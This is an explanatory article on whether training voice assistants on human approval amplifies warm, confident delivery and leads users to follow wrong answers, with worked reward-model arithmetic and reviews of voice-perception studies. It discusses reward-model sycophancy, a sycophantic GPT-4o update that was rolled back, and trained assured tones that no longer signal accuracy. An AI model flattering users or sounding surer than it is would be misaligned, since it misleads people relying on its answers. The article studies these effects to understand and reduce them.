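# Does training voice assistants on human approval make them sound more trustworthy than they are?

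## How voice assistants are trained and what warranted reliance means

A voice assistant is an AI system that answers users in synthetic speech. Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa made voice assistants familiar, and newer ones such as ChatGPT Voice hold open-ended conversations on almost any subject. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) reports that more than 150 million people talk to ChatGPT each week, through voice conversation or dictation.

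Developers increasingly train voice assistants by having people listen to replies and indicate which they like, then adjusting the model to produce more replies like those. People also respond socially to voices, even ones they know are synthetic. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) reviews decades of research in which listeners attributed personality to fairly crude computer voices and were polite to them. Training on approval might therefore favour warmth, confidence and humanlike prosody (the pitch, pace, loudness, stress and pausing of speech) so much that users rely on an assistant more than its accuracy justifies. Evidence that people prefer these cues would not be enough to show that training amplifies them, or that they lead anyone to follow a wrong answer.

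### Two ways to produce speech

In the older design, speech-recognition software turns the user's words into text, a language model writes a reply, and text-to-speech (TTS) software turns the reply into audio. Siri, Alexa and the first version of ChatGPT Voice all worked this way. Only text passes between the components. *TASTE2* (2026), a paper on spoken dialogue systems, points out that this lets developers improve each component separately, but also means that the user's emotion, prosody and speaking rate never reach the language model. Similarly, the TTS software receives no information about how likely a sentence is to be true beyond what the wording conveys.

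The alternative is a speech-native model, which takes in and produces audio without a separate TTS step. Since the same network produces both the words and their delivery, a single round of training can change both. If a listener prefers a reply because it sounds reassuring, training may make the model's tone more reassuring, its wording more reassuring, or both. Developers of a chain can still train every component on approval, and the components may well drift in the same direction, but they do so separately. *FlexSpeech* (2025), for instance, applies preference training (adjusting a model so that it produces more of what people score highly) to a TTS system, where only delivery can change. *Speech-Worthy Alignment for Japanese SpeechLLMs via Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) applies it to wording alone. In that study, combining preference training with an instruction to answer in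 a spoken style raised scores on a test of spoken-style answers by 18%.

Many recent systems fall between the two designs. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes an Alibaba model in which a "Thinker" generates text and a "Talker" generates speech. The Talker receives the Thinker's internal representations as well as its text, so it can adjust loudness or emotion to the conversation, but the team trains the two parts separately. In OpenAI's GPT‑Live, released in July 2026, one model listens and speaks continuously. It passes harder questions to a text model in the background, then brings the result back into the conversation. A caution in the background model's answer presumably reaches the user only if the speaking model keeps it. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* still recommends the chain to anyone who wants to inspect the text before the user hears it.

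Training words and delivery together is also harder than it might seem when one network produces both. In *WavAlign*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) tried giving each spoken reply a single score and training on that. The content often improved, but the speech got worse. They attribute this to how the score is spread over the reply. A few text tokens (the units in which a model generates its output) carry most of the useful signal, while a long run of speech tokens receives a weak and noisy one. Reward models, the automatic judges described below, also agreed with people less well on sound than on content. Chen and colleagues therefore restrict preference training to the text tokens and keep the speech steady by having the model imitate good examples. So a speech-native design allows training on approval to change words and delivery together, but not every developer of such a model necessarily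 trains it that way.

### Approval signals and what they omit

An approval signal is any human judgement that a developer uses to improve a model. The oldest one in speech work is the naturalness rating, a listener's score for how natural or human a voice sounds. It covers only the voice, so a clip that gives the wrong train time can still get full marks. Gausen and colleagues observe that synthetic voices are now so good that the traditional rating methods are becoming saturated, and researchers learn less and less from them.

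Side-by-side choices avoid that ceiling, since a listener can prefer one of two excellent voices, but they lose the strength of the preference and the reason for it. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, measured some of this loss. They took 100 prompts with two replies each and had some people read the replies while others heard the same words in a neutral synthetic voice. Everyone scored each reply on a hidden 100-point scale and then picked a winner or declared a tie. The median gap between the two scores was 20 points for listeners and 34 for readers, a difference that the choices alone would not show. Both groups favoured whichever reply came second. When scores were averaged within each group, listeners and readers agreed on the better reply for only 53 of the 100 prompts, which is close to a coin toss. In audio, a reliable average took about nine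 raters per reply, and a single rater was a poor guide.

Those listeners at least judged the reply as a whole. Developers can also ask narrower questions. When OpenAI compared GPT‑Live with its predecessor, people held matched conversations of five to ten minutes, said which they preferred overall, and judged turn-taking, interruptions, flow and naturalness. OpenAI presents this as an evaluation and does not say that the judgements were used in training, but the questions give a fair picture of how a developer checks whether a voice product has improved. Separate tests covered scientific reasoning and web search.

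A thumbs-up is an attractive signal because it takes one tap and comes from real use. But only some users bother to give one, usually before they could have found out whether the answer was right. Everyone who keeps using an assistant provides a signal by doing so, knowingly or not. *IceBreaker for Conversational Agents* (2026) lists clicks and comparative judgements among the signals that developers already use to fit language models to users' preferences, and continued use is a behavioural signal, as clicks are. But people return for many reasons, including habit and company, and someone who never discovers that an answer was wrong has no reason to stop because of it.

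### From choices to a changed model

Suppose a user asks when the last train leaves. Reply A, in a warm, lively voice, gives 11:40 and adds that there is plenty of time. Reply B, in a flatter voice, gives 11:10 and suggests checking the board. The developer plays both to 100 listeners, and 73 choose A.

The next step is to fit a reward model, a model trained to predict approval signals. It assigns each reply a score, r, and the standard Bradley–Terry formula turns two scores into a predicted choice:

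P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If the scores are equal, the formula predicts an even split. Fitting moves the scores apart until the prediction matches the listeners' choices. Here that takes a gap of about 1 between r_A and r_B, with r_A higher, since exp(−1) is roughly 0.37 and 1/(1 + 0.37) is 0.73. Only the gap matters, so scores of 1 and 0 give the same prediction as 5 and 4. A real reward model learns from thousands of such pairs and can then score replies that no listener has heard.

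Developers can also choose the preferred version in each pair by a fixed rule, without asking listeners. In *SDiaReward*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the Bradley–Terry method to train a reward model for spoken dialogue on about 11,600 such pairs. They labelled a human recording as better than a synthetic copy of the same dialogue, and a version with fillers and broken-off phrases as better than one in written style. The model picked the human recording in about 97% of test pairs. The preference for humanlike cues (features of speech or wording that suggest a person) was here an assumption built into the training data.

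The developer then uses the reward model to train the assistant by reinforcement learning. In one common version, the assistant generates several replies to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes the above-average replies more likely. Training on the score alone can produce speech that scores well but sounds odd, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the original model. *FlexSpeech* gives the usual objective, which is to maximise the average reward minus β times the distance from the original model. A larger β keeps the model closer to the original.

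The size of β matters a good deal for amplification. In theory, the best policy under this rule multiplies each reply's original probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Say the assistant gave replies A and B equally often before training. The table shows how often it would give A afterwards.

| Value of β | Share of replies that are A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 88% |
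| 0.25 | 98% |

At β = 1, the assistant gives each reply in proportion to how many listeners prefer it. At β = 0.25, it gives almost everyone the majority's preferred reply, which 27 of the 100 listeners did not want. Real training only approximates this optimum, but it can still turn a modest majority preference into near-uniform behaviour without anyone intending it.

Developers can also skip the reward model and train directly on the choices. The best-known method is direct preference optimization (DPO). For each pair, it measures how much the odds of the chosen reply over the rejected one have risen in the trained model compared with the original. It then multiplies that change by a constant, puts the result into the same S-shaped function as the Bradley–Terry formula, and adjusts the model until the output matches the listeners' choices. If the constant equals β, the train example ends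 at the same percentages as before.

The Qwen Team first trained the Talker, the part of Qwen3.5-Omni that produces speech, on more than 20 million hours of speech. They then used DPO to train it on preference pairs in several languages, built from human annotations. Five months later, *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026) described a different method, in which the developers first align the Thinker with human preferences and then use reward signals from the Thinker to train the Talker. The immediate reward for speech therefore comes from a model rather than a listener. As late as November 2024, the survey *WavChat* (2024) described preference training for spoken dialogue models as "virtually absent", although developers had begun to use it on TTS.

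Suppose the last train leaves at 11:10. Reply B was correct, but the calculation doesn't include that fact, because accuracy affects preference training only through the raters' choices. If the 100 listeners had had a timetable, most would presumably have chosen B, and the same procedure would have pushed the assistant towards the correct and more cautious reply. The argument that approval training favours persuasive delivery depends largely on how often raters can check the replies they are judging.

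### Trust, reliance and when reliance is warranted

Stated trust is what a user reports, for example by rating the assistant four out of five for trustworthiness. Reliance is acting on its answer. The traveller who hears 11:40 and orders dessert without checking a timetable is relying on the assistant, however she would rate it. Stated trust and reliance can differ. Many people say they distrust a gadget but do what it suggests, while others praise it and check its answers anyway.

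Over-reliance means following an answer when it is wrong. For example, if the assistant tells a diner that her train leaves later than it does, she may stay for dessert and miss it. Under-reliance means rejecting an answer when it is right. If the assistant correctly tells her the train leaves at 11:10, but she doesn't believe it because she remembers a later train, she misses the 11:10 too. This is one reason to be wary of treating distrust as the safe choice.

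Trusting an assistant more is therefore not in itself a mistake. For example, an assistant might be right on 90% of questions about ordinary timetables and 60% of questions about engineering works, while a traveller's own memory is right on 70% of each. Over 50 questions of each kind, a traveller who ignores the assistant gets 70 right. One who always follows it gets 75 right, even though she follows 25 wrong answers. One who follows it on timetables but trusts her memory on engineering works gets 80 right.

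The third traveller comes closest to warranted reliance, meaning reliance that matches how often, and on which questions, the assistant is right. Unlike the second, she has discrimination, the ability to follow right answers and reject wrong ones. A voice that made the first traveller as trusting as the second would help her, but the same voice would harm the third if it led her to follow the assistant on engineering works too. A voice that sounded hesitant about engineering works and sure about timetables might lead the second traveller to rely on the assistant as the third does, so humanlike prosody could in principle improve reliance as well as distort it.

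An early warning appeared in OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, a safety report dated August 2024. GPT‑4o, released that year, processed text, images and audio in a single network. The report noted that models' factual errors can lead to misplaced trust, and that a humanlike, high-fidelity voice might make this worse, "leading to increasingly miscalibrated trust". It also says that OpenAI aligns its models to human preferences after their initial training, but does not connect the two points.

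The warning was a conjecture. OpenAI cited sources for it but did not test whether people followed wrong answers more readily when they heard them. Its nearest experiment concerned political persuasion. Across more than 3,800 participants, GPT‑4o's audio clips shifted opinion 78% as much as human clips did, and conversations with it 65% as much as conversations with a person. Because those figures compare a synthetic voice with a human one, they don't show whether a warmer synthetic voice would have persuaded more people than a plainer one. Changing a political opinion is also different from acting on a factual answer.

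Two years later, OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reported voice-specific safety tests in six categories, including self-harm, illicit behaviour and "emotional reliance", meaning dependence on the assistant for emotional support. GPT‑Live‑1 scored 0.82 on emotional reliance, down from its predecessor's 0.88, but the difference was not statistically significant. None of the six categories covers users who act on wrong answers.

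## The argument that approval training favours persuasive delivery

In the last-train example, most listeners chose a warm wrong reply over a flat correct one, and training then made the warm reply more common. To turn that example into a general worry about voice assistants, one has to accept three claims:

1. Preference: people who judge replies favour certain cues, such as a warm tone or an assured delivery, even when those cues have no bearing on accuracy.
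2. Amplification: preference training makes the assistant use the favoured cues more often.
3. Reliance: users who hear more of those cues follow wrong answers more often.

Each claim could be false even if the others are true. Listeners may love a warm voice, but if the developer applies preference training only to the text tokens, the tone of voice may not change. Training may make an assistant much warmer, but its users may enjoy the warmth and still check the answers as they did before. A voice can also mislead people without approval training, for instance because the company hired a persuasive actor.

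### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a developer plays listeners many pairs of replies, one warm and one plain, and asks which one in each pair they prefer.

| Type of pair | Share of all pairs | How often the warm reply wins |
|---|---|---|
| Both replies equally accurate | 80% | 70% |
| Warm reply wrong, plain reply right | 10% | 34% |
| Warm reply right, plain reply wrong | 10% | 82% |

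These listeners do care about accuracy, since about two-thirds of them reject the warm reply when it is wrong. Overall, though, they prefer the warm reply 0.8 × 70% + 0.1 × 34% + 0.1 × 82% = 67.6% of the time. If the reward model can detect warmth but not accuracy, the Bradley–Terry formula converts that rate into a reward gap of ln(0.676/0.324), or about 0.74, in favour of warm replies.

More careful listeners would hardly change this. If they caught every error, the warm reply would lose every pair in the second row and win every pair in the third. It would then win 66% of all pairs, and the gap would be 0.66. Warm and plain replies are wrong equally often here, so penalising errors doesn't put warm replies at a disadvantage. Their lead comes from the 80% of pairs in which accuracy favours neither reply. Even if listeners caught every error, the lead would disappear only if the warm reply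 were the only wrong reply in about 29% of pairs and the only right one in none.

### How β turns a preference into a habit

Written out, the optimum behind the earlier table of β values is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives a short derivation. The distance from the original model is the average of log(new/old), so training maximises the average of reward − β log(new/old). Dividing by β and flipping the sign turns this into minimising the average of log(new / (old × exp(reward/β))). Apart from a constant, that is the distance between the new model and the right-hand side of the formula, and it reaches its minimum of zero when the two are identical.

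*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) offers a more intuitive reading, treating the original model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence for updating it. A smaller β gives the evidence more weight. As β approaches zero, the trained model comes to produce only the highest-scoring replies among those the original model could produce.

Suppose the assistant originally used the warm style 5% of the time, or at odds of 1 to 19. At β = 0.5, the reward gap of 0.74 multiplies those odds by about 4.4, and the warm style rises to about 19%. At β = 0.1, the same gap multiplies the odds by roughly 1,600, and the style rises to about 99%. Both values are plausible, since Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 as their default for text models and 0.5 for summarising.

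Repeated training has a similar effect. Developers often update a model that has already had preference training, and the updated model can serve as the new starting point. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, in theory, k such rounds are equivalent to one round with β divided by k. If the reward gap stayed the same, five rounds at β = 0.5 would take the warm style from 5% to 19%, 50%, 81%, 95% and 99%. These percentages are a rough guide, since real training only approximates the optimum. In the paper's experiments, the equivalence held for the reward model's score, but repeated rounds did better on the true objective than a single round with a low β.

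The closest formal treatment of amplification concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that optimisation makes a model agree with a false belief more often exactly when agreement is positively correlated with the exponential term in the formula across the original model's replies. They then tested whether publicly available reward models favour agreement. For each question containing a user's mistaken belief, they generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of questions. When the researchers generated several replies from a model and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others.

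So optimisation has no built-in bias towards pleasing people. It pushes in whichever direction the reward gap points, and for warmth in spoken replies, researchers have to measure that gap rather than simply assume that results from text apply. In the study by Broukhim and colleagues, readers and listeners agreed on the better reply barely more often than chance. Both groups scored longer replies higher, but length mattered less to the listeners.

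### How a cue stops being informative

A speaker's voice carries some information about whether an answer is right. In *Cognitive and metacognitive markers of memory retrieval performance in speech prosody* (Wilschut, Sense and van Rijn, 2026), 40 people learned Lithuanian words, said the English translations aloud and rated their own confidence. Louder answers were slightly more likely to be correct (a correlation of 0.12). A rising pitch at the end went with lower confidence (−0.12) but was barely related to accuracy (−0.04). These signals are weak, but a listener with nothing else to go on would be right to give them a little weight.

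In another example, also with invented numbers, the assistant's voice is much more informative than that. It answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. It sounds assured on 60% of its right answers and only 20% of its wrong ones. Listeners like the assured tone, and the reward model gives that tone the same bonus of 0.74 whether the answer is right or wrong.

| | Answers in an assured tone | Share of those that are right | Wrong answers in an assured tone |
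|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 520 | 92% | 40 of 200 |
| After training, β = 0.5 | 798 | 87% | 104 of 200 |
| After training, β = 0.1 | 999 | 80% | 199 of 200 |

By the last row, an assured answer is no more likely to be right than the assistant's answers overall. A user who had learned to follow assured answers and check the rest would once have followed 40 wrong answers and would now follow 199, although the assistant is just as accurate as before. An unassured tone is now a better warning of a wrong answer, but she would hear it less than once in 1,000 answers.

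Something similar happens in text. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked models to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. The ratings were fairly spread out before preference training and bunched near the top afterwards.

The arithmetic doesn't establish the reliance claim, because it assumes that the user keeps using her old rule. She might notice that the assistant sounds sure of everything and stop paying attention to its tone. Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues (2021), in *Listeners' perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker*, give some reason to think this would be difficult. They randomly varied the pitch, loudness and duration of made-up words, then played 880 pairs to each of 20 French speakers and asked which version sounded more certain. In a separate session, the same people judged which sounded more dishonest. Much the same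 pattern, including a falling pitch, made a voice sound both certain and honest. Further experiments indicated that listeners pick up this pattern automatically. Telling them that the speaker might be trying to deceive them changed how some judged honesty, but not how certain the speaker sounded to them. The experiments didn't test whether listeners would rely on a voice that sounded certain, because nobody was given an answer to follow or reject.

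### Where the argument could break down

The worked example assumed a reward model that can't detect errors. A model that can detect them would treat the three types of pair differently. When a warm wrong reply is paired with a plain right one, the listeners' 34% implies a gap of 0.66 against the warm reply, and training at β = 0.5 would cut its share from 5% to about 1%. Raters who catch errors therefore offer protection, provided that the reward model learns to detect similar errors in unrated replies.

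Many raters won't catch false answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who asked the question also judges the reply, because people tend to prefer answers that repeat their own misconceptions. In a voice product, the person who gives the thumbs-up is the one who asked. Hiring more raters may not help either. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that people who work under the same conditions can share a bias, and discarding the ratings they disagree on won't remove it.

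If a favoured cue tracks accuracy, a preference for it is partly a preference for right answers, and users have good reason to heed it. The assured tone in the table above did track accuracy at the start, but giving it the same bonus on every answer eroded that connection. To keep the connection, the developer would have to reward assurance on good answers and hesitation on bad ones. Leng and colleagues did this for stated confidence by retraining a reward model to score high confidence above low confidence on preferred answers, and the reverse on rejected ones. Models trained with it had better-calibrated confidence and comparable or higher accuracy. However, the method relies on raters' preferences to decide which answers are good, so it inherits any mistakes the raters missed. A spoken version would also need recordings of the same words in different tones.

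Developers can also reward accuracy directly, using an automatic check instead of listeners' opinions. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the same formula applies to both kinds of reward. If the original assistant answers a question correctly 80% of the time, then at β = 0.5 a bonus of 1 for a correct answer would cut wrong answers from 20% to about 3%. But warm and plain replies get the same bonus if they are correct and none if they are wrong, so the remaining wrong answers would be as warm as they would have been without the bonus. The user could still be better off. If she followed a fifth of the original assistant's wrong answers and follows all of the retrained assistant's, she now follows about three wrong answers per 100 questions instead of four.

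There is some evidence that rewarding accuracy works in speech, at least when accuracy means saying what the script asks for, whether or not the script is true. *Preference Optimization for Non-Verbal Vocalization Synthesis* (2026) trained a system to produce the requested words and non-verbal sounds correctly, using an error rate combined with an automatic naturalness score. Among listeners who had a preference, 57% judged the trained version's words more accurate, but listeners showed no clear preference on naturalness.

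Rewarding accuracy does not guarantee that a real product will avoid sycophancy, because much depends on how much weight each reward gets. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT‑4o that the company began to withdraw three days after its release. OpenAI already combined several rewards, covering correctness, helpfulness and whether users liked the replies. The update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

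People may also dislike too much warmth. Díaz, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI*, review research in which misjudged humanlike features caused frustration or eeriness, and excessive ones distracted users. Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026) found in *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* that people don't always prefer the most human-sounding voice. If raters prefer moderate warmth to gushing, the formula favours it too, and training shouldn't push the voice to an extreme. This is only partly reassuring, because a moderately warm voice may well be more believable than a gushing one.

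The dislike of gushing replies also has to show up in the data. A reward model that has never scored a gushing reply may extrapolate from examples in which the warmer reply was better, and a low β gives the assistant more freedom to move towards such replies. Before OpenAI released the GPT‑4o update, the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, although some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. Attempts to correct a bias can also overshoot. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that several recent reward models, whose developers had tried to remove a preference for long answers, penalised correct answers for being wordy. A developer who tries to correct for warmth could similarly end up with an assistant that sounds cold even when it is right.

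### Rival explanations

An assistant can sound warm, confident and human without any training on approval, by imitating the recordings it learned from. People in those recordings breathe, hesitate and vary their tone, and a model that copies them well will do the same. In the formula, imitation sets the old probability. If the recordings alone led an assistant to use a warm style 60% of the time, the same reward gap at β = 0.5 would raise that to 87%. Someone who examined only the finished assistant might attribute all of its warmth to approval training, when most of it was there beforehand. If the recordings had contained no warm speech, the old probability would be close to zero and training would have little to amplify.

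The other alternative is deliberate product design. According to OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024), the company worked with casting directors in 2023 to find its first five voices. The criteria included "an approachable voice that inspires trust" and one that was "warm, engaging, confidence-inspiring". OpenAI was therefore looking for a trustworthy sound before any user could rate the result. Díaz and colleagues describe a more general version, in which developers add humanlike features because they believe users prefer systems that communicate as people do. Design and approval can overlap, since a company might choose between two actors by testing which one users like better, but this selection by approval wouldn't involve preference training.

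The three explanations lead to different predictions. If imitation is responsible, the cues should be present before approval training. If design is responsible, they should change when the company changes the actor or the instructions it gives the model. If approval training is responsible, the cues should be more common after that training than before it, with the voice and instructions held fixed, and the increase should be larger when β is lower. The right fix depends on the cause, since collecting better ratings won't do much about a voice that a casting director chose because it sounded trustworthy.

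## Experiments on how people judge synthetic voices

The argument about approval training depends on the sound of a voice changing what people think of the speaker, even when the speaker is a machine. Researchers have tested this since the early 1990s, mostly by asking people to rate what they saw or heard. In these experiments, a voice tends to make a machine seem more human. Its effects on trust are smaller and less consistent, and some reverse from one task to another.

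### Computers as social actors

Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford University, and his colleagues tested whether known findings about how people treat each other still held when a computer replaced one of the people. In a talk titled *Computers Are Social Actors*, Nass (1992) reported that experienced computer users gave less weight to a computer's praise of itself than to praise of it from elsewhere, as they would with a person. *Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia*, an early paper on the same idea, found that people treated different voices as distinct agents.

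The best-known experiment was about politeness. People usually give a kinder answer to a teacher who asks "How was my lesson?" than to a third party who asks about the teacher. In *Are People Polite to Computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999), participants completed a task with a text-based computer and then evaluated that computer on the same machine, on an identical machine or on paper. Those who used the same machine gave more positive and more uniform ratings. A second experiment produced the same result with computers that spoke. Each experiment had only 30 participants.

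Nass and his colleague Byron Reeves thought that such responses were automatic, and that experience with computers shouldn't make much difference, because human brains evolved when only living creatures, mostly people, behaved socially. Heyselaar (2023) tested this in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* by repeating the text version with 132 people and the original scripts. The computer taught each participant 20 facts about American culture, gave them a test and praised its own teaching. In the original experiment, people who evaluated the computer on the same machine rated it 5.6 on the rating index, while those who used a different machine rated it 4.5. In the replication, both groups rated it 5.7.

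Heyselaar concludes that people may respond socially to a technology only while it is new. She also notes that her participants may have assumed the two computers were connected and been polite on both. A paper questionnaire might have helped distinguish these explanations, but she left it out because people may answer differently on paper for other reasons. She used no sound, so the result with speaking computers could still hold.

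It is unclear how much of this carries over to current assistants. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) notes that the original experiments typically involved a single encounter with a computer that followed fixed rules. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that people will keep treating chatbots socially, because chatbots are still new and give stronger social cues than a desktop computer. But if Heyselaar is right, the effect should weaken as voice assistants become ordinary, and people trying a new voice should respond to it more strongly than its regular users do.

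The politeness result also matters for approval signals. If people are still polite to machines that speak, an assistant that asks "Was that helpful?" in its own voice will get higher ratings than a separate survey would, regardless of how good its answers are.

### Adding a voice, or the word "I"

*Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger experiment, with 2,165 American adults. Each asked a simulated language model 20 ready-made questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. Everyone read the same answers, but about half also heard a synthetic female voice speak them. The answers began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found".

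After each answer, participants rated how accurate it was, how risky an error would be, and whether they would check it elsewhere. At the end, they rated the system's overall trustworthiness and how human it seemed.

| Rating | Adding speech | Saying "I" instead of "the system" |
|---|---|---|
| Humanness of the system | Higher | No clear effect |
| Accuracy of the answers | Higher | Higher for medication, lower for careers |
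| Risk if an answer is wrong | No clear effect | Lower for medication, higher for careers |
| Intention to check elsewhere | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Overall trustworthiness | No clear effect | No clear effect |

In one exception, people were slightly more likely to say they would check travel answers if the system both spoke and said "I", but with so many comparisons this could easily be due to chance.

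Speech had a modest effect on accuracy ratings. On the usual reading of the paper's statistical model, hearing the answer raised a typical participant's chance of calling it "completely accurate" from about 33% to 38%. The topic mattered more, with that chance at about 29% for medication and 44% for careers. Speech had its smallest effect on medication, about half the average.

The standard error reported for the accuracy result, 0.004, looks too small. A standard error measures how far an estimate might be off by chance. The same comparison between the same people has a standard error of 0.03 for risk and 0.04 for checking. If the true figure for accuracy is also about 0.03, speech still has a clear effect, but the evidence for the effects of "I" on accuracy is much weaker.

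Cohn and colleagues speculate that "I" made the system sound like an expert on medication but more subjective about careers. They also suggest that people may have stopped noticing the opening phrase, while the voice lasted for the whole answer. Speech's lack of effect on risk ratings is less surprising, because participants rated the consequences of an error, not its likelihood. Taking the wrong medicine is just as dangerous whether someone read the advice or heard it.

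Participants who found the system more human also rated it more trustworthy. Adding speech raised humanness without raising overall trustworthiness, so this correlation doesn't establish that humanness produces trust. One of the five humanness scales ran from "incompetent" to "competent", so the measures of humanness and trustworthiness partly overlap.

*Talking body* (Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people trust an assistant more when its voice sounds more human. Its 785 participants watched a three-minute video in which an assistant, either a speaker or a robot, booked a holiday. The assistant had a basic synthetic voice, a more advanced one, a man's recorded voice, or that recording edited to sound robotic. The main analysis left out the edited recording because it turned out to be unpleasant. Of the other three voices, people rated the basic one as the least human,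 but trust did not clearly differ between them. This was true whether the questions treated the assistant as a person (competence, benevolence and integrity) or as a tool (functionality, helpfulness and reliability), though the difference on the tool questions narrowly missed statistical significance. In most groups the median trust rating was already 6 out of 7, perhaps because the booking went smoothly, so a better voice could not have raised it much.

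### Pitch and pace

In *The sound of trustworthiness*, Belin, Boehme and McAleer (2017) created a trustworthy and an untrustworthy "hello" from the acoustic features of recordings that listeners had rated high or low. They also made intermediate and exaggerated versions and asked 500 people to rate them. The more trustworthy "hello" began and ended at a higher pitch and dipped in the middle. In the experiments by Goupil and colleagues, however, a falling pitch made invented words sound both certain and honest. The results may differ because a greeting benefits from sounding friendly and a statement from sounding sure, but the two studies also used different languages and methods.

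Maltezou-Papastylianou, Scherer and Paulmann (2025), in *How do voice acoustics affect the perceived trustworthiness of a speaker?*, reviewed 24 studies, 21 of which looked at pitch. Two of those measured the pitch of the listener's voice rather than the speaker's. The other 19 divide as follows.

| Result for pitch | Human speakers | Voice-based agents |
|---|---|---|
| Listeners trusted higher or more varied pitch more | 2 | 5 |
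| Listeners trusted lower pitch more | 4 | 0 |
| It depended on what the speaker said | 1 | 0 |
| No clear effect of average pitch | 4 | 3 |

These studies seem to favor a higher or livelier voice for an assistant, but some changed pitch together with pace or loudness, and some used recorded human voices for the agent.

The way researchers collect judgments can also reverse the result. Two of the studies used the same collection of recordings of Scottish people saying "hello". In one, listeners rated each voice on a nine-point scale and judged higher-pitched men more trustworthy. In the other, listeners chose between a raised and a lowered version of the same recording and trusted the lower one more. The rating study compared different speakers, which might explain part of the conflict. Still, developers could train an assistant's pitch in opposite directions depending on whether they collect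 scores or side-by-side choices.

Faster speech often sounds more competent. In a Japanese study in the review, 466 people watched the same woman speak at 330 or 510 syllables a minute, and the faster version seemed more trustworthy. But the best pace seems to depend on the task. When an on-screen character played a barista, people trusted a louder, faster, higher-pitched voice more. When a character gave health advice, they trusted a softer, slower, lower-pitched voice more. The barista and health studies changed all three features together, so they can't show how much was due to pace, but they do suggest that a voice that suits one task may not suit another.

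*Evoking trust in smart voice assistants* (2026) separately varied an assistant's pace (fast or slow) and intonation (a lot or a little) in an online experiment with 580 people. When the assistant spoke fast, more intonation made people feel more drawn to it. Those who felt more drawn to it also trusted it more, partly because they saw it as more human. However, the researchers controlled only the voice, and participants themselves rated how drawn they felt to the assistant, how human it seemed and how much they trusted it. Someone who already trusts voice assistants might well give higher ratings on all three.

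### Pauses, fillers and confident delivery

There is much less evidence on pauses and fillers such as "um". Maltezou-Papastylianou and colleagues list pause duration among the features researchers have studied but give no separate result for it, and they do not list fillers. This gap matters because Lu and colleagues built a preference for speech with fillers into their reward model. A filler might make an assistant sound more human, less sure of itself, or both, and these impressions could have opposite effects on trust.

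The closest evidence concerns doubtful delivery as a whole, including a hesitant tone and an uneven pace. In *Does Speech Prosody Shape Social Perception Equally for AI and Human Voices?* (2025), eight people recorded ten statements about geography and trivia, once confidently and once doubtfully. A commercial voice assistant's software then cloned their voices, bringing the total to 320 clips. Forty Chinese listeners rated every clip on 16 seven-point scales, from loudness to friendliness.

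The human originals scored higher on most scales, by 1.36 standard deviations for humanlikeness and 0.60 for both friendliness and trustworthiness. But clips that sounded more confident got better ratings for both kinds of voice. The table gives the change in each rating, in points, when a clip's confidence rating was one standard deviation higher.

| Rating | Human voice | Cloned voice |
|---|---|---|
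| Trustworthiness | 0.97 | 1.05 |
| Pleasantness | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Naturalness | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Humanlikeness | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| Friendliness | 0.21 | 0.56 |

If these figures are right, a developer can reward confidence without asking listeners about it. Listeners who rate a synthetic voice only for naturalness or pleasantness will tend to score the confident version higher, and a reward model trained on their ratings will learn to do the same.

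The analysis used listeners' confidence ratings of the clips rather than whether the speaker had recorded each clip confidently or doubtfully. A listener who liked a clip could have rated it higher on every scale, which would produce the same pattern. Comparing the two recorded versions directly would have avoided this problem.

The researchers also condensed the 16 scales into a few broader dimensions. Livelier and more confident speech went with greater social appeal for human voices but not for cloned ones. They take this to mean that listeners treat AI voices as outsiders whose expressiveness counts for less. The result is hard to interpret because the statistical method makes the dimensions uncorrelated across all the clips together, so any link among the human voices alone depends partly on how much the human and cloned voices differ.

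### Emotional tone and who people think is speaking

Bruder, Breda and Larrouy-Maestri (2025), in *Attractive synthetic voices*, had 75 Americans listen to eight voices, four of them synthetic, say one short sentence in four emotional tones. For both human and synthetic voices, people found the ones that sounded happy to them more attractive and were more willing to interact with the speaker, while voices that sounded sad or angry scored lower.

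The listeners in that study heard isolated clips, and people in a conversation may react differently. Bruder and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Zhu and colleagues in which people talked with a chatbot that used Alexa's voice. Making the voice more expressive did not change how human, likable or engaging the users found the chatbot, though it did affect the ratings of outsiders who judged the same interactions. A developer who pays listeners to rate recordings may therefore reward expressiveness that makes little difference to the people using the product.

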